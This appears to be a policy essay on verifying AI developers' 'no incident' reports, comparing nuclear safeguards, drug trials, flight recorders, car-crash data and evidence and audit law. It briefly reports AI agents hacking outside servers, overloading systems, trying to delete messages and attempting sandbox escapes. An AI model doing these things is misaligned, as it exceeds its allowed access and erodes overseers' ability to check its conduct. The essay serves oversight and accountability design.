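FlashProve is not ready for incident logs. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, while many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions, and each step an agent takes can depend on much of what came before. Pogorelec also reports that the team does not promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code all match. The code that produces the proofs has not been formally verified, which is a bigger risk for the developer than for the auditor. A faulty prover might leak information about the weights, but a sound verifier would still reject a false proof.

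If the length limit disappeared, a developer could prove only a sample of its models' replies. It could put all the replies in a hash chain, lodge the latest hash, and then let an outsider choose which replies to prove. Proving one in 1,000 would add about 7% to the chip time at FlashProve's lower figure. If 1% of the logged replies came from some other model, 300 random proofs would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time. A single doctored transcript out of a million would almost certainly go undetected, unless the outsider already had a reason to ask for it. A valid proof would show only what the model wrote, so the outsider would still need a second record to confirm what the model's commands did.

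## How other industries check a report that nothing happened

Nuclear inspectors, drug regulators, air accident investigators and car safety regulators can read original records as well as reports about them. Most of them gained this access, or had to widen it, after a failure. Their cases, like that of American hospitals' reports of harm to patients, show how much people can learn from the records that is missing from the report.

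### Nuclear material, declared and undeclared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reports to the United Nations, checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has agreed to these checks under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The country declares what material it has and where, and its plants keep the detailed accounts. IAEA inspectors visit on a regular schedule, whether or not they suspect anything. They audit the accounts, take samples, and check the agency's own seals and cameras. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 such checks, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

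The accounts are useful because uranium that enters a plant must either still be there or have left. In an invented example, a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg, so it should have 550 kg left. Inspectors measure 547 kg. Whether the 3 kg shortfall matters depends on the measurement error. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 3 kg, chance alone would produce a shortfall at least that large about one year in six. If the standard deviation is 1 kg, that would happen about once in 700 years, and the plant would need to explain the shortfall.

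The IAEA also has an agreed measure of how much nuclear material matters, called a significant quantity. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out a bomb. Because it aims to check such stocks about once a month, it could report that its verification of Iran's stock was overdue (IAEA, 2025).

But an audit of declared material cannot find undeclared material. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities, even though it had a full inspection agreement with the IAEA. Until then, according to a 2002 IAEA booklet, inspectors' routine access was generally limited to "strategic points" in declared facilities, so they could have done this work perfectly and still missed the programme.

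The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a country's safeguards agreement. A country that adopts it has to declare much more, including its plans and its trade in certain equipment. Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site and to other places where related work might be happening. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* says that, depending on the location, they may ask for access to resolve a question about a declaration or to "assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities". The second ground does not require any sign of wrongdoing.

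The agency's annual conclusions reflect the difference in access. The table combines the rules in the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* with its 2024 figures. It leaves out the eight countries with other kinds of agreement, including the five recognised nuclear powers.

| What the IAEA was able to do | What it concluded | Countries in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Used the Additional Protocol, finished its evaluation and found no sign of undeclared material or activities | "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | 75 |
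| Had the Additional Protocol but had not finished evaluating whether undeclared material existed | "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | 61 |
| Inspected declared material only, without an Additional Protocol | The same statement about declared material | 31 |
| Worked under an outdated agreement for countries with very little material | No conclusion | 15 |
| Had no agreement in force | No conclusion | 3 |

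When the IAEA limits its conclusion to "declared" material, it has not ruled out a hidden nuclear program like Iraq's. The agency is also willing to wait before drawing the stronger conclusion, which covers undeclared material too. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), 63 countries with an Additional Protocol were still without that conclusion for 2025. The agency could not draw it for Ukraine either, because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented it from verifying some material, although it had found nothing that suggested a proliferation concern. AI developers rarely distinguish between finding nothing and being able to conclude that there was nothing. Anthropic's first search in July 2026 left out a set of transcripts, so in the IAEA's terms it could support only a conclusion about declared material.

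### What inspectors found in Iran and South Africa

Iran has long said that it declared everything. Inspectors visited three undeclared locations there in 2019 and 2020, while Iran was provisionally applying the Additional Protocol, and found man-made uranium particles at all three. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes one of them, Varamin, as a pilot plant that processed uranium from 1999 to 2003. Most of its buildings were demolished in 2004, but sixteen years later the soil still held particles consistent with that work. Iran nevertheless repeated in March 2024 that it had "completely declared" its material and activities.

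Physical evidence of this kind is hard but not impossible to destroy. Iran cleared and levelled a fourth location, Lavisan-Shian, so thoroughly that inspectors saw no point in making a new visit. A deleted transcript is more like Lavisan-Shian than Varamin, unless another machine kept a trace of what the agent did.

The IAEA cannot force a country to admit its inspectors. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) told Iran that without reports on its affected facilities, and access to verify them, it could not conclude that Iran had diverted nothing. In November Iran was still keeping inspectors out of an enrichment plant, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency can refuse to conclude that nothing was diverted and report that refusal to its board, which can refer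 the matter to the UN Security Council. METR can also refuse to endorse a developer's claim, but it has no equivalent body to report to.

Access can also support a declaration, as it did in South Africa. The country joined the treaty in 1991 and declared its stocks, and the agency sent a team to check whether the list was complete. The IAEA reported in 1992 that the team chose which facilities' old operating records to audit. The team found no evidence of anything missing from the list, but its calculations of how much uranium-235 had passed through two enrichment plants didn't balance.

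South Africa then let the team examine many thousands of operating records from the older plant, which had made the bomb-grade uranium. These included technical reports on unusual chemical losses. The gap shrank substantially. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as the country had declared. It left the discrepancy at the other plant for later. By then the agency had made 22 inspection missions in under two years, and the government had opened every facility the agency asked to see.

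In March 1993, partway through this work, South Africa's president announced that the country had once built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. It had completed six devices and part of a seventh. The announcement did not invalidate the inventory, because the bomb-grade uranium had gone back into the declared stock before the agreement took effect, and the team could trace it through transfer records. Officials had kept no such records for the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, because they considered it ordinary metal. A developer deciding which agent logs to store could easily make the same mistake.

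### Medicines and the files behind Study 329

A drug company holds the data from the trials it pays for, and the clinics that treated the patients keep the original medical records. When the company applies to sell the drug in the United States, it must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tables of data on individual patients, along with the full case report forms of patients who died or who left a trial because of a side effect. The FDA can ask for the other forms and send inspectors to compare them with a clinic's records. The European Medicines Agency has relied more on companies' own trial reports and has only recently experimented with analysing patients' data itself. Both regulators have strong leverage because the company cannot sell the drug without approval.

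Doctors and patients usually see only the published article. Study 329 compared two antidepressants, paroxetine and imipramine, with a placebo in 275 depressed adolescents. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, enrolled them between 1994 and 1997. In their 2001 article, Martin Keller and colleagues called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective".

An FDA reviewer, who could see more of the data, noticed that GSK had filed many side effects under "emotional lability", an odd term for events that turned out to include suicidal thoughts and acts. He asked the company to explain. The FDA later had outside experts reclassify such events across 24 antidepressant trials in young people. About 4% of those on the drugs had shown suicidal thinking or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo, and in 2004 the agency ordered its strongest type of warning.

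The published article stayed as it was. In 2015 Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329*, published in the *BMJ*. They used the company's full trial report, which a legal settlement had already made public, and persuaded GSK to let them see about 77,000 pages of case report forms. On the main measure of depression, patients improved by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, differences that chance could easily explain.

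The safety figures changed more. The article had acknowledged suicidal or self-harming behaviour in five patients on paroxetine, while the reanalysis counted 11, or about 12% of the group. Most of the change came from grouping events differently, so an outsider who accepted the company's categories and checked the arithmetic would have found little wrong. The full extent of the harm "became apparent only when the data were made available for reanalysis".

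One member of the team had done paid work for lawyers suing GSK over the trial, so the team had to guard against its own bias. But GSK held the same forms and could have pointed to any patient the team had misclassified. GSK said in its defence that regulators had known about the suicide risk for years. That is true, and it's a good argument for letting regulators see patient data, but it doesn't explain why doctors reading the article should have gone on seeing the lower number.

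Access was slow even with GSK's consent, because the reanalysts had to read the forms through a remote connection that showed one screen at a time. They spent about 1,000 hours on the files of 93 patients, or around 11 hours per patient. This covered a third of the patients, with a focus on those who had withdrawn from the trial or become suicidal.

### Cockpit recordings that lasted two hours

An airline owns its cockpit voice recorders, but after a serious accident or incident it must preserve the recording for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB can take custody of the recorder. If the NTSB is not involved, the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can do so. Neither agency has to show first that the crew did something wrong, and the airline gets the recorder back afterwards.

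Pilots accept cockpit voice recorders partly because the law limits who can hear the recordings and how they can be used. The NTSB cannot release the audio to the public, though it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. The FAA cannot use a recording to fine pilots or act against their licences.

For decades the main weakness was the short recording time. Most recorders in American aircraft have had to keep only the latest two hours, and they record over anything older. A crash usually cuts the power, which preserves the last two hours. After a near miss, the aircraft often flies on and the recorder keeps running, eventually erasing the event unless someone remembers to switch it off after landing. Recordings of events that seemed minor at the time are therefore the most likely to be lost.

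In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway next to it. It came down to about 100 feet and flew over two aircraft on the taxiway before it began to climb. By the time the airline's managers understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had erased the cockpit conversation. Investigators could still establish what the aircraft had done and found several serious safety problems, but they had no direct evidence of what the pilots thought they were looking at or how tired they were. Someone investigating an AI incident with the model's commands but not its chain of thought would be in a similar position.

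According to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), the NTSB listed 14 events from 2003 to 2018 whose recordings were gone, and by January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more. The NTSB had asked for 25-hour recorders in October 2018. The international standard and European law already required them on large commercial aircraft built from 2021. Congress required them on American airliners built after mid-May 2025, and the FAA extended the requirement to more types of aircraft in February 2026. Airlines have until May 2030 to replace the recorders in their existing planes.

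The longer recorder costs at most about $5,200 more, so neither technology nor money explains the delay well. The FAA received 37 comments about privacy. Pilots and their unions worried that managers would misread private remarks, that prosecutors would use recordings in criminal cases, and that crews would talk less openly as a result, which could cause accidents. AI developers make the same argument about candour. The FAA decided that investigators' needs mattered more. It pointed to the limits on its own use of recordings but admitted that it can't control what an airline does with them after getting the recorder back.

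The change to 25 hours also suggests basing a retention period on how long people usually take to realise that something happened. That is often a day for a flight, but for an AI agent it can be months, well beyond a 30-day retention period, as with Anthropic's break-in of January 2026.

### Crashes of automated cars

Carmakers hold most of the data on how their automated systems behave, because the cars send it to company servers. Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving systems and advanced driver assistance. A crash can count if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, regardless of fault. This trigger is much better than the one in SB 53, California's AI law, because a company can apply it without first working out the software's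 goal. As first issued, the order also required companies with nothing new to report to confirm that every month.

The order requires a report but not the recordings, although NHTSA can demand those too. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its cameras filmed this, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to a law firm Cruise hired to investigate.

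Cruise's written report to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. In meetings with regulators the next day, staff tried to play the full video but did not mention what it showed after the first stop, and a bad internet connection may have kept some viewers from seeing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the earlier part. It heard about the rest from another agency, obtained the complete video ten days after the meeting, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, plus $1.5 million to NHTSA.

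Cruise's written report would have misled readers even if every statement in it had been accurate, because it implied that nothing important happened after the car stopped. The people who caught this had the video, so they did not need to be better engineers than Cruise's own.

*Benavides v. Tesla* involved data that Tesla said it did not have. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

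Tesla said for years that it could not find the detailed data from the crash. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered it from a chip in the car's computer. They also found signs that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla found its copy only after that, and denied having hidden anything on purpose. The plaintiffs could disprove Tesla's statement that the data was missing because the car still existed and they had access to it.

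In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible (Claims Journal, 2026) and ordered it to pay $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive (Value the Markets, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*). Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed a brief on its side. *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) lists the case as pending, and no decision seems to have followed. The Chamber objects to the size of the punitive damages and to what it sees as an expansion of product liability law, so the appeal may have little to do with the missing data.

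### Where the comparisons fail

| | Nuclear material | Medicines | Aviation | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the record? | The country and its plants; the IAEA has its own seals, cameras and samples | The drug company and the clinics | The airline, until investigators take the recorder | The carmaker, with some data left in the car |
| Who may read it? | IAEA inspectors | Regulators; outside researchers if the company agrees | Accident investigators; the public may get a transcript | Regulators, and people who sue |
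| What triggers access? | A regular schedule, or a question about undeclared activity | An application to sell the drug | An accident or serious incident | A crash, then a demand or a lawsuit |
| What did access do to a report of "nothing"? | Contradicted Iran's; largely supported South Africa's | Raised the count of suicidal patients on paroxetine from 5 to 11 | Came too late to hear the Air Canada crew | Exposed Cruise's omission and Tesla's error |
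| Main failure as a model for AI | No agreed unit of account | Far larger logs | Private user content | Models that change between events |

The nuclear system depends on a quantity that inspectors can weigh. The closest equivalent for AI may be a count of tokens, though it is not as good. If a developer's chips generated 10 billion tokens during a series of tests and the transcripts contain 9 billion, then a tenth of the record is missing. An outsider would need a count that the developer could not edit, perhaps from a cloud provider. Ordinary data loss would also make the result less clear, as it did in the Hugging Face transcripts. AI has no counterpart to the 25 kg either, because a gram of hidden uranium is too little for a bomb, but an agent's most harmful command may be only ten words long. Comparing token counts could reveal that a whole set of runs was missing, as in Anthropic's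 July search, but not that a single line had been deleted.

Study 329 had 275 patients, while Anthropic's September search covered about 481 million transcripts. At 11 hours per transcript, 1,000 people working full time would need more than 2,500 years to read them all. The reanalysts saved time by starting with a list of patients who had dropped out, and an investigator checking AI logs could start with runs that ended abnormally or that staff had stopped. But that list could miss an agent that broke into a stranger's server and then finished its task normally, whereas clinics fill in a form for every patient who leaves a trial. The AI models that do most of the reading may also misclassify harms, much as GSK's coding did.

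A cockpit recorder captures a few employees at work, whose unions can negotiate how others use the recordings. The FAA's reasoning that safety outweighs privacy is harder to apply to ChatGPT's logs, which include the medical worries of people who never agreed to be part of an investigation and whose words usually have nothing to do with it. The reasoning does apply to a developer's internal tests, where the only people in the logs are likely to be staff and, sometimes, the owner of a system that an agent attacked.

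Investigators of an air crash can usually examine other aircraft of the same type, and years of safe flights by that type are evidence about the next flight. Cars change more often, as when Tesla updates its software over the internet, and AI models change faster still. Anthropic released several in 2026 alone, so a clean record may describe a model that few people still use. The old version may also be unavailable when investigators want it. For example, the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was unavailable to METR. A rule modelled on flight recorders would therefore also have to make the developer keep the model's weights, its instructions and the software around it in working order for at least as long as it keeps the logs.

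## Who must prove it when the records are missing

Even developers with a legal duty to keep logs will lose some of them. A rule giving outsiders access to logs must therefore also settle which side loses the dispute when logs are missing and nobody can fill the gap. American law already has several such rules, for trials, medical records, power plants and company accounts, and they differ a good deal.

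They are easiest to compare on one invented case. A developer tests its agents for hacking ability year-round. In April it reports no incidents in March, citing an incident register with no entry for the month and a search of the raw logs that found nothing. But the logs for 10 to 15 March, six of the month's 31 days, are gone. The company blames a storage fault.

By the rule of three, 25 clean days are compatible with an incident rate of up to about 12% a day. At that rate, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one incident in the six missing days. If the developer also has complete, clean logs for the rest of the past year, making 359 clean days in all, the upper limit falls below 1% a day and the chance for the six days falls to about 5%. Both estimates assume that the logs were lost for reasons unrelated to what happened on those days.

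### When a missing entry counts as evidence

US courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 803(7) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, makes an exception that lets a party use a missing entry in a business's records to prove that something did not happen, if the business regularly recorded that kind of event. The other side can keep the evidence out by showing that the source of the information or other circumstances "indicate a lack of trustworthiness".

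vLex's *§ 33.11 Absence Of Business Records* gives the example of a stolen rental car. To show that no customer had hired it, a witness can testify that a search of the company's computer found no rental for that time. This is good evidence because a rental company records every rental in order to get paid.

A developer has less reason to record every incident, and its staff may not recognise one. An opponent could therefore argue that the developer's register was never a regular record of incidents, citing American hospitals, which had to track harm to patients and still missed half of it. A separate rule for government records requires a "diligent search", but Rule 803(7) does not mention one, so the opponent would have to raise a poor search as a reason to distrust the developer's evidence.

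For 10 to 15 March there is no log from which an entry could be missing, so the developer could at best rely on its logs for the other 25 days. North Carolina's version of the rule, quoted in UNC School of Government's *Absence of Records*, makes this clearer by requiring records that the business "regularly made and preserved".

Raw logs may not count as hearsay, because the federal definition covers only assertions by a person. The dispute would then be about whether the logging system is reliable. In late 2025, the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules was seeking public comment on an amendment on machine-generated evidence (Furman, 2025, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

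### When a court may assume the worst

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic evidence that a party has lost. A judge first asks three things:

1. Should the party have preserved the information because it was in a lawsuit or had reason to expect one?
2. Did it lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore the information or get it from somewhere else?

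If the answer to all three is yes and the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting both sides tell the jury about the loss. The judge may go further only after a finding that the party acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of the information. The judge can then presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the whole case against the party.

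Before this rule took effect in December 2015, federal appeals courts in several regions had allowed courts to assume the worst about information lost only through carelessness, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*. The drafting committee rejected that approach. It reasoned in its note, in U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, that information lost through negligence "may have been favorable to either party", so assuming the worst could tip a trial in a way that the information itself would not have.

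Courts have applied this strictly, even to video of police and state officers. Richard Hoffer sued the city of Yonkers, New York, over an arrest in which officers tasered him, and a video of the arrest was missing. National Law Review's *Second Circuit* reports that the appeals court required a finding of intent to deprive him of the video, on the balance of probabilities. In *Carrie Gregory v. State of Montana*, the state's surveillance system had automatically deleted the original footage, leaving only a phone recording of the screen that a state officer had made at the suggestion of Gregory's lawyer. The appeals court held that the trial judge had no authority to settle an issue against the state without finding intent.

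A hypothetical example illustrates the committee's reasoning. Suppose there was a 10% chance of an incident during the six missing days, and storage faults erase the logs for such a period 5% of the time, whether or not there was an incident. If these faults are the only cause of gaps, the missing logs don't change the 10% estimate. But if a developer with an incident to hide would also destroy the logs 20% of the time, a gap would follow 24% of incidents and only 5% of periods without one. The gap would then raise the chance of an incident to about 35%.

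However, an incident involving AI agents can leave a gap in the logs that nobody at the company intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an internal server so heavily that it went down, and some tried to delete messages. If the agents had wiped the March logs, the gap would be strong evidence of an incident even if no employee had done anything wrong. Rule 37(e) would still probably not let a court presume that the missing logs were unfavorable to the developer, because the developer did not intend to deprive anyone of them.

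The rule also does not apply to information lost before the duty to preserve began. This limit matters more for claims that nothing went wrong, because the duty begins when a lawsuit is expected, and nobody expects one over an incident that nobody has noticed. A court may consider whether the developer broke another legal duty to keep its logs, but the committee warns that such a breach does not settle whether the rule applies.

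The rule also lets the judge decide who must prove that the loss did any harm. The committee thought it could be unfair to put that burden on the party that did not lose the information, since its contents may be hard to establish.

### Presumed breaches of medical privacy

HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, has the clearest shift in the burden of proof. Under eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions*, in the online edition of the federal regulations, improper access to a patient's information counts as a breach unless the hospital or insurer "demonstrates that there is a low probability" that someone compromised it. The organisation must consider at least four factors:

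- what the information was, and how easily it could identify someone;
- who got it;
- whether that person actually acquired or viewed it;
- how far the organisation has since reduced the risk.

Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital that cannot show a low probability that patient data was compromised has to notify the patients. There are narrow exceptions, such as when an employee opens the wrong file in good faith and does not improperly use or share the information.

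The earlier test, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.402 Definitions* (2010), counted improper access as a breach only if it posed "a significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm". *Benefits Law Update*, a newsletter from the law firm Verrill, suggests that this gave organisations more room to avoid notifying people than regulators had intended. The presumption replaced this test in 2013.

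The change matters most when logs are missing. Suppose a thief gets into a hospital's database with a stolen password, and the hospital has no record of which files the thief opened. Under the old test, the hospital could have argued that it had no evidence of a significant risk and not told the patients. Now it has to notify them, because it cannot show that the risk is low.

But the presumption applies only once someone knows of improper access. In the March case there is only a gap in the records, so a similar rule for AI would not require the developer to do anything.

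### Filling gaps with high numbers

Many American power plants must measure the sulphur dioxide in their chimneys every hour and hold an allowance for each ton they emit. When a monitor breaks down, the plant cannot count the missing hours as zero and must instead use a number set by Part 75 of the federal environmental regulations. The table follows eCFR's *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, and the last column uses as an example an invented plant that usually emits about 200 parts per million.

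| Share of operating hours with valid data | Short gaps | Longer gaps | Value for a long gap at the invented plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: the average of the hour before and the hour after | The 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average if that is higher | 260 |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | The 95th percentile, or the average if that is higher | 300 |
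| 80% to 90% | The highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same | 420 |
| Below 80% | The highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | The same | 900 |

The values filled in for missing readings are high because a plant's operators know when it is emitting more than usual. Suppose the equipment that removes the sulphur fails and emissions double from 200 to 400. If missing readings were filled in with the usual 200, the operators could halve their reported emissions by switching off the monitor. They gain nothing by doing so if the value filled in is 420.

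The regulations are less strict when other evidence exists. A plant needs no substitute value if an approved backup monitor was recording, according to another section published by eCFR. It can sometimes use a lower value if other readings show that its pollution controls were working during the gap, according to J. J. Keller's *Units with add-on emission controls*. But under J. J. Keller's *Initial missing data procedures*, a plant with no earlier valid data has to use the maximum potential concentration.

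The result for the March case depends on the counting period. eCFR's *§ 75.32 Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* normally uses the last 8,760 operating hours, a year of continuous running. Six lost days are 144 hours, so a plant with no other gaps would have data for 98.4% of the year and would use the 90th percentile. Counting March alone would give 80.6%, so the plant would have to use its highest recent value, and one more lost day would put it in the worst band.

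The method works badly for rare events. If the developer had logged no incidents in the weeks before the gap, the 90th percentile and the highest recent value would both be zero, and the filled-in record would still show no incidents in March. Only the lowest band would give a different answer, because it uses the maximum possible value, and nobody knows the maximum number of incidents a developer could have.

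This method would work better for something that happens every day, such as blocked attempts by agents to leave their sandbox. If the average were 40 a day and the 90th percentile were 70, the developer would have to add 420 attempts for the six missing days instead of 240. That would give the developer a reason to keep its logs, but nobody could tell from the total whether any attempt had succeeded.

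### What an auditor would sign

An auditor can check how much a company's customers owe by writing to them. The auditor can ask for a reply either way (a positive confirmation request) or only if the figure is wrong (a negative one). *AS 2310* (2023), a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, does not accept negative requests alone as sufficient evidence, because silence could mean that the customer agrees or that they never opened the letter. If five customers have wrong balances and each has a 20% chance of replying, there is about a one-in-three chance that the auditor will hear from none of them.

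Negative requests can still supplement other checks. This might be reasonable where the auditor has tested the company's controls and judged the risk of error to be low, or where there are many small, similar accounts. If a positive request gets no reply, the auditor can't treat that as agreement and has to follow up and, if that fails, look for other evidence.

Incident-reporting laws such as SB 53 work much like negative requests, since the state hears from a developer only when something goes wrong. They are weaker in one way, because the state relies on the company it is checking, while an auditor writes to an outsider who knows the answer. The quarterly reports that Arnold and Llerena favour would be closer to positive requests. Writing to possible victims would be of limited help, since those Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing and might sincerely have replied that all was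 well.

Auditors also distinguish between two kinds of conclusion. After a full audit with a good result, the auditor states that the accounts "are presented fairly, in all material respects" (PCAOB's *AS 3101*). After the more limited review that companies get for their quarterly figures, the accountant writes only "we are not aware of any material modifications" that the figures need, or, under international standards, that "nothing has come to our attention". This weaker conclusion is called negative assurance. PCAOB's *AS 4105 ARM Amendment* explains that a review consists mainly of analysing the figures and questioning the people responsible for them, and is "substantially less in scope than an audit". METR gave this weaker kind of assurance, and worded it as such, when it stated in August that an initial scan had given it "no evidence" of agents hacking third parties.

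If records are missing, the auditor may be unable to give a clean opinion. Depending on how important the missing work is, PCAOB's *AS 3105* allows the auditor either to give a qualified opinion, that the accounts are fair "except for" the matter in question (quoted in Center for Audit Quality, 2020), or to disclaim, which means giving no opinion at all. An auditor of the March report would probably give a qualified opinion if the developer had run only a few routine tests on the missing days, and disclaim if it had run its most dangerous ones. Unlike a judge under Rule 37(e), the auditor doesn't have to decide whether anyone lost the logs on purpose before withholding a clean opinion.

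### The March gap with and without a clue

Most of these rules were not written for AI developers, so the table applies some of them by analogy. In the last column, a firewall record that survived on another machine shows an agent connecting to a stranger's server on 12 March.

| Rule | With the gap alone | With the firewall record |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 803(7) | The developer can probably use the lack of an entry for 25 days, but not for the other six | The opponent has a reason to call the register untrustworthy, and the judge may exclude it |
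| Rule 37(e) | No penalty unless the developer already had reason to expect a lawsuit | A duty to preserve may have begun on 12 March, but the court can presume the worst only if the developer lost the logs on purpose |
| HIPAA's presumption | Does not apply | The developer must treat the event as a break-in unless it can show a low probability of one, which is hard without the logs |
| Part 75 | The developer enters the 90th percentile for each missing hour, which is zero if it had no earlier incidents | The same |
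| Audit | A clean opinion "except for" 10 to 15 March, or no opinion | No clean opinion until the auditor learns what the agent did |

Under any of these approaches, missing records alone are not enough to conclude that an incident happened. But only the auditor would stop the developer from reporting, without qualification, that nothing went wrong in March.

### Should developers carry the burden?

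Shifting the burden can mean two things. The developer might only have to produce some evidence about the missing days, and the other side would still have to prove that there was an incident. Presumptions in federal civil trials normally work this way, under a rule reproduced in Open Casebook's *Hearsay*. Or the developer might have to persuade the regulator or judge that nothing happened, as a hospital must under HIPAA.

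The main argument for shifting the burden of proof to the developer is that the developer controls the logs and can prevent their loss by paying for backups, while an outsider cannot. If the logs disappear, an outsider usually cannot prove that anything went wrong, so the developer's report stands. A developer that spends too little on storage may therefore appear to have had fewer problems than a rival that keeps everything.

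The burden would not always be hard to meet. If the cloud provider's bill showed that the test machines were switched off from 10 to 15 March, the developer would have answered the question without any transcripts. Developers who expected to need such evidence would have a reason to keep a second set of records, as power plants keep backup monitors.

However, records are often lost innocently. Most of the transcripts OpenAI gave METR had gaps, partly because of container resets, and a rule that presumed an incident from any gap would have applied to all of those. Part 75 shows how to avoid this by treating short gaps neutrally and becoming harsher only as gaps lengthen or accumulate. The standard of proof also has to be realistic. Zhao proved that no log can show by itself that it is complete, so a developer required to prove its case with certainty would always fail. HIPAA's "low probability"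 standard is more reasonable.

Shifting the burden of proof could also penalise honesty. The developer in the example admitted that six days were missing, but a rival that never checked its logs for gaps would have no known gap to explain. The rule would work only if an outsider had an independent list of the logs that should exist. Without that list, a careless company might even invent plausible entries for the missing days.

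Privacy is the most serious problem. The committee that drafted Rule 37(e) found that fear of severe penalties had led companies to spend "excessive effort and money on preservation". The same fear could lead an AI developer to keep every user's conversations indefinitely in case someone asks about them. A rule could exempt chats that a company deletes on a published schedule, such as after 30 days, but it would need to set a minimum period so that companies couldn't publish a schedule of one day. Requiring companies to keep chats for that period would bring back some of the privacy problem.

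Internal tests hardly raise this problem, so the case for shifting the burden of proof is much stronger for tests than for chats. The case is also stronger when the consequence is mild. It seems fair that a developer with a six-day gap in its logs should lose the right to report "no incident in March" and should have to let an outsider examine whatever records survive. But if the developer has had a clean year and the gap came from an ordinary storage fault, the chance of a break-in may be 5% or less, so fining it for a presumed break-in would be hard to justify.

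### What AI law already does

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive comes closest to such a rule. It covers software, including AI, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. A person who claims compensation must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. A court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this.

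However, the order covers only evidence the company has. A developer that refused to hand over its March logs would face the presumption, but one that had already lost them might well not. The directive also compensates only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it after a break-in.

A proposed AI Liability Directive would have gone a little further. Courts would have presumed that a company had breached its duty of care if it disobeyed a court order to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk AI system. The presumption would not have covered logs lost before the order, and the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

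American judges have drafted a two-step rule for a different AI problem, fake evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) describes the draft as a possible Rule 901(c). A party that calls a video a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the video would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The committee had not approved the draft when it published the book in May 2026.

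The same two steps could work for missing logs. An outsider would first have to produce some sign of trouble on the days the logs don't cover, such as the firewall record of 12 March. The developer would then have to show that there was probably no incident. This would protect a company that had only suffered a storage fault. But it would not help with an incident that left no trace outside the lost logs, or whose victim never noticed it.
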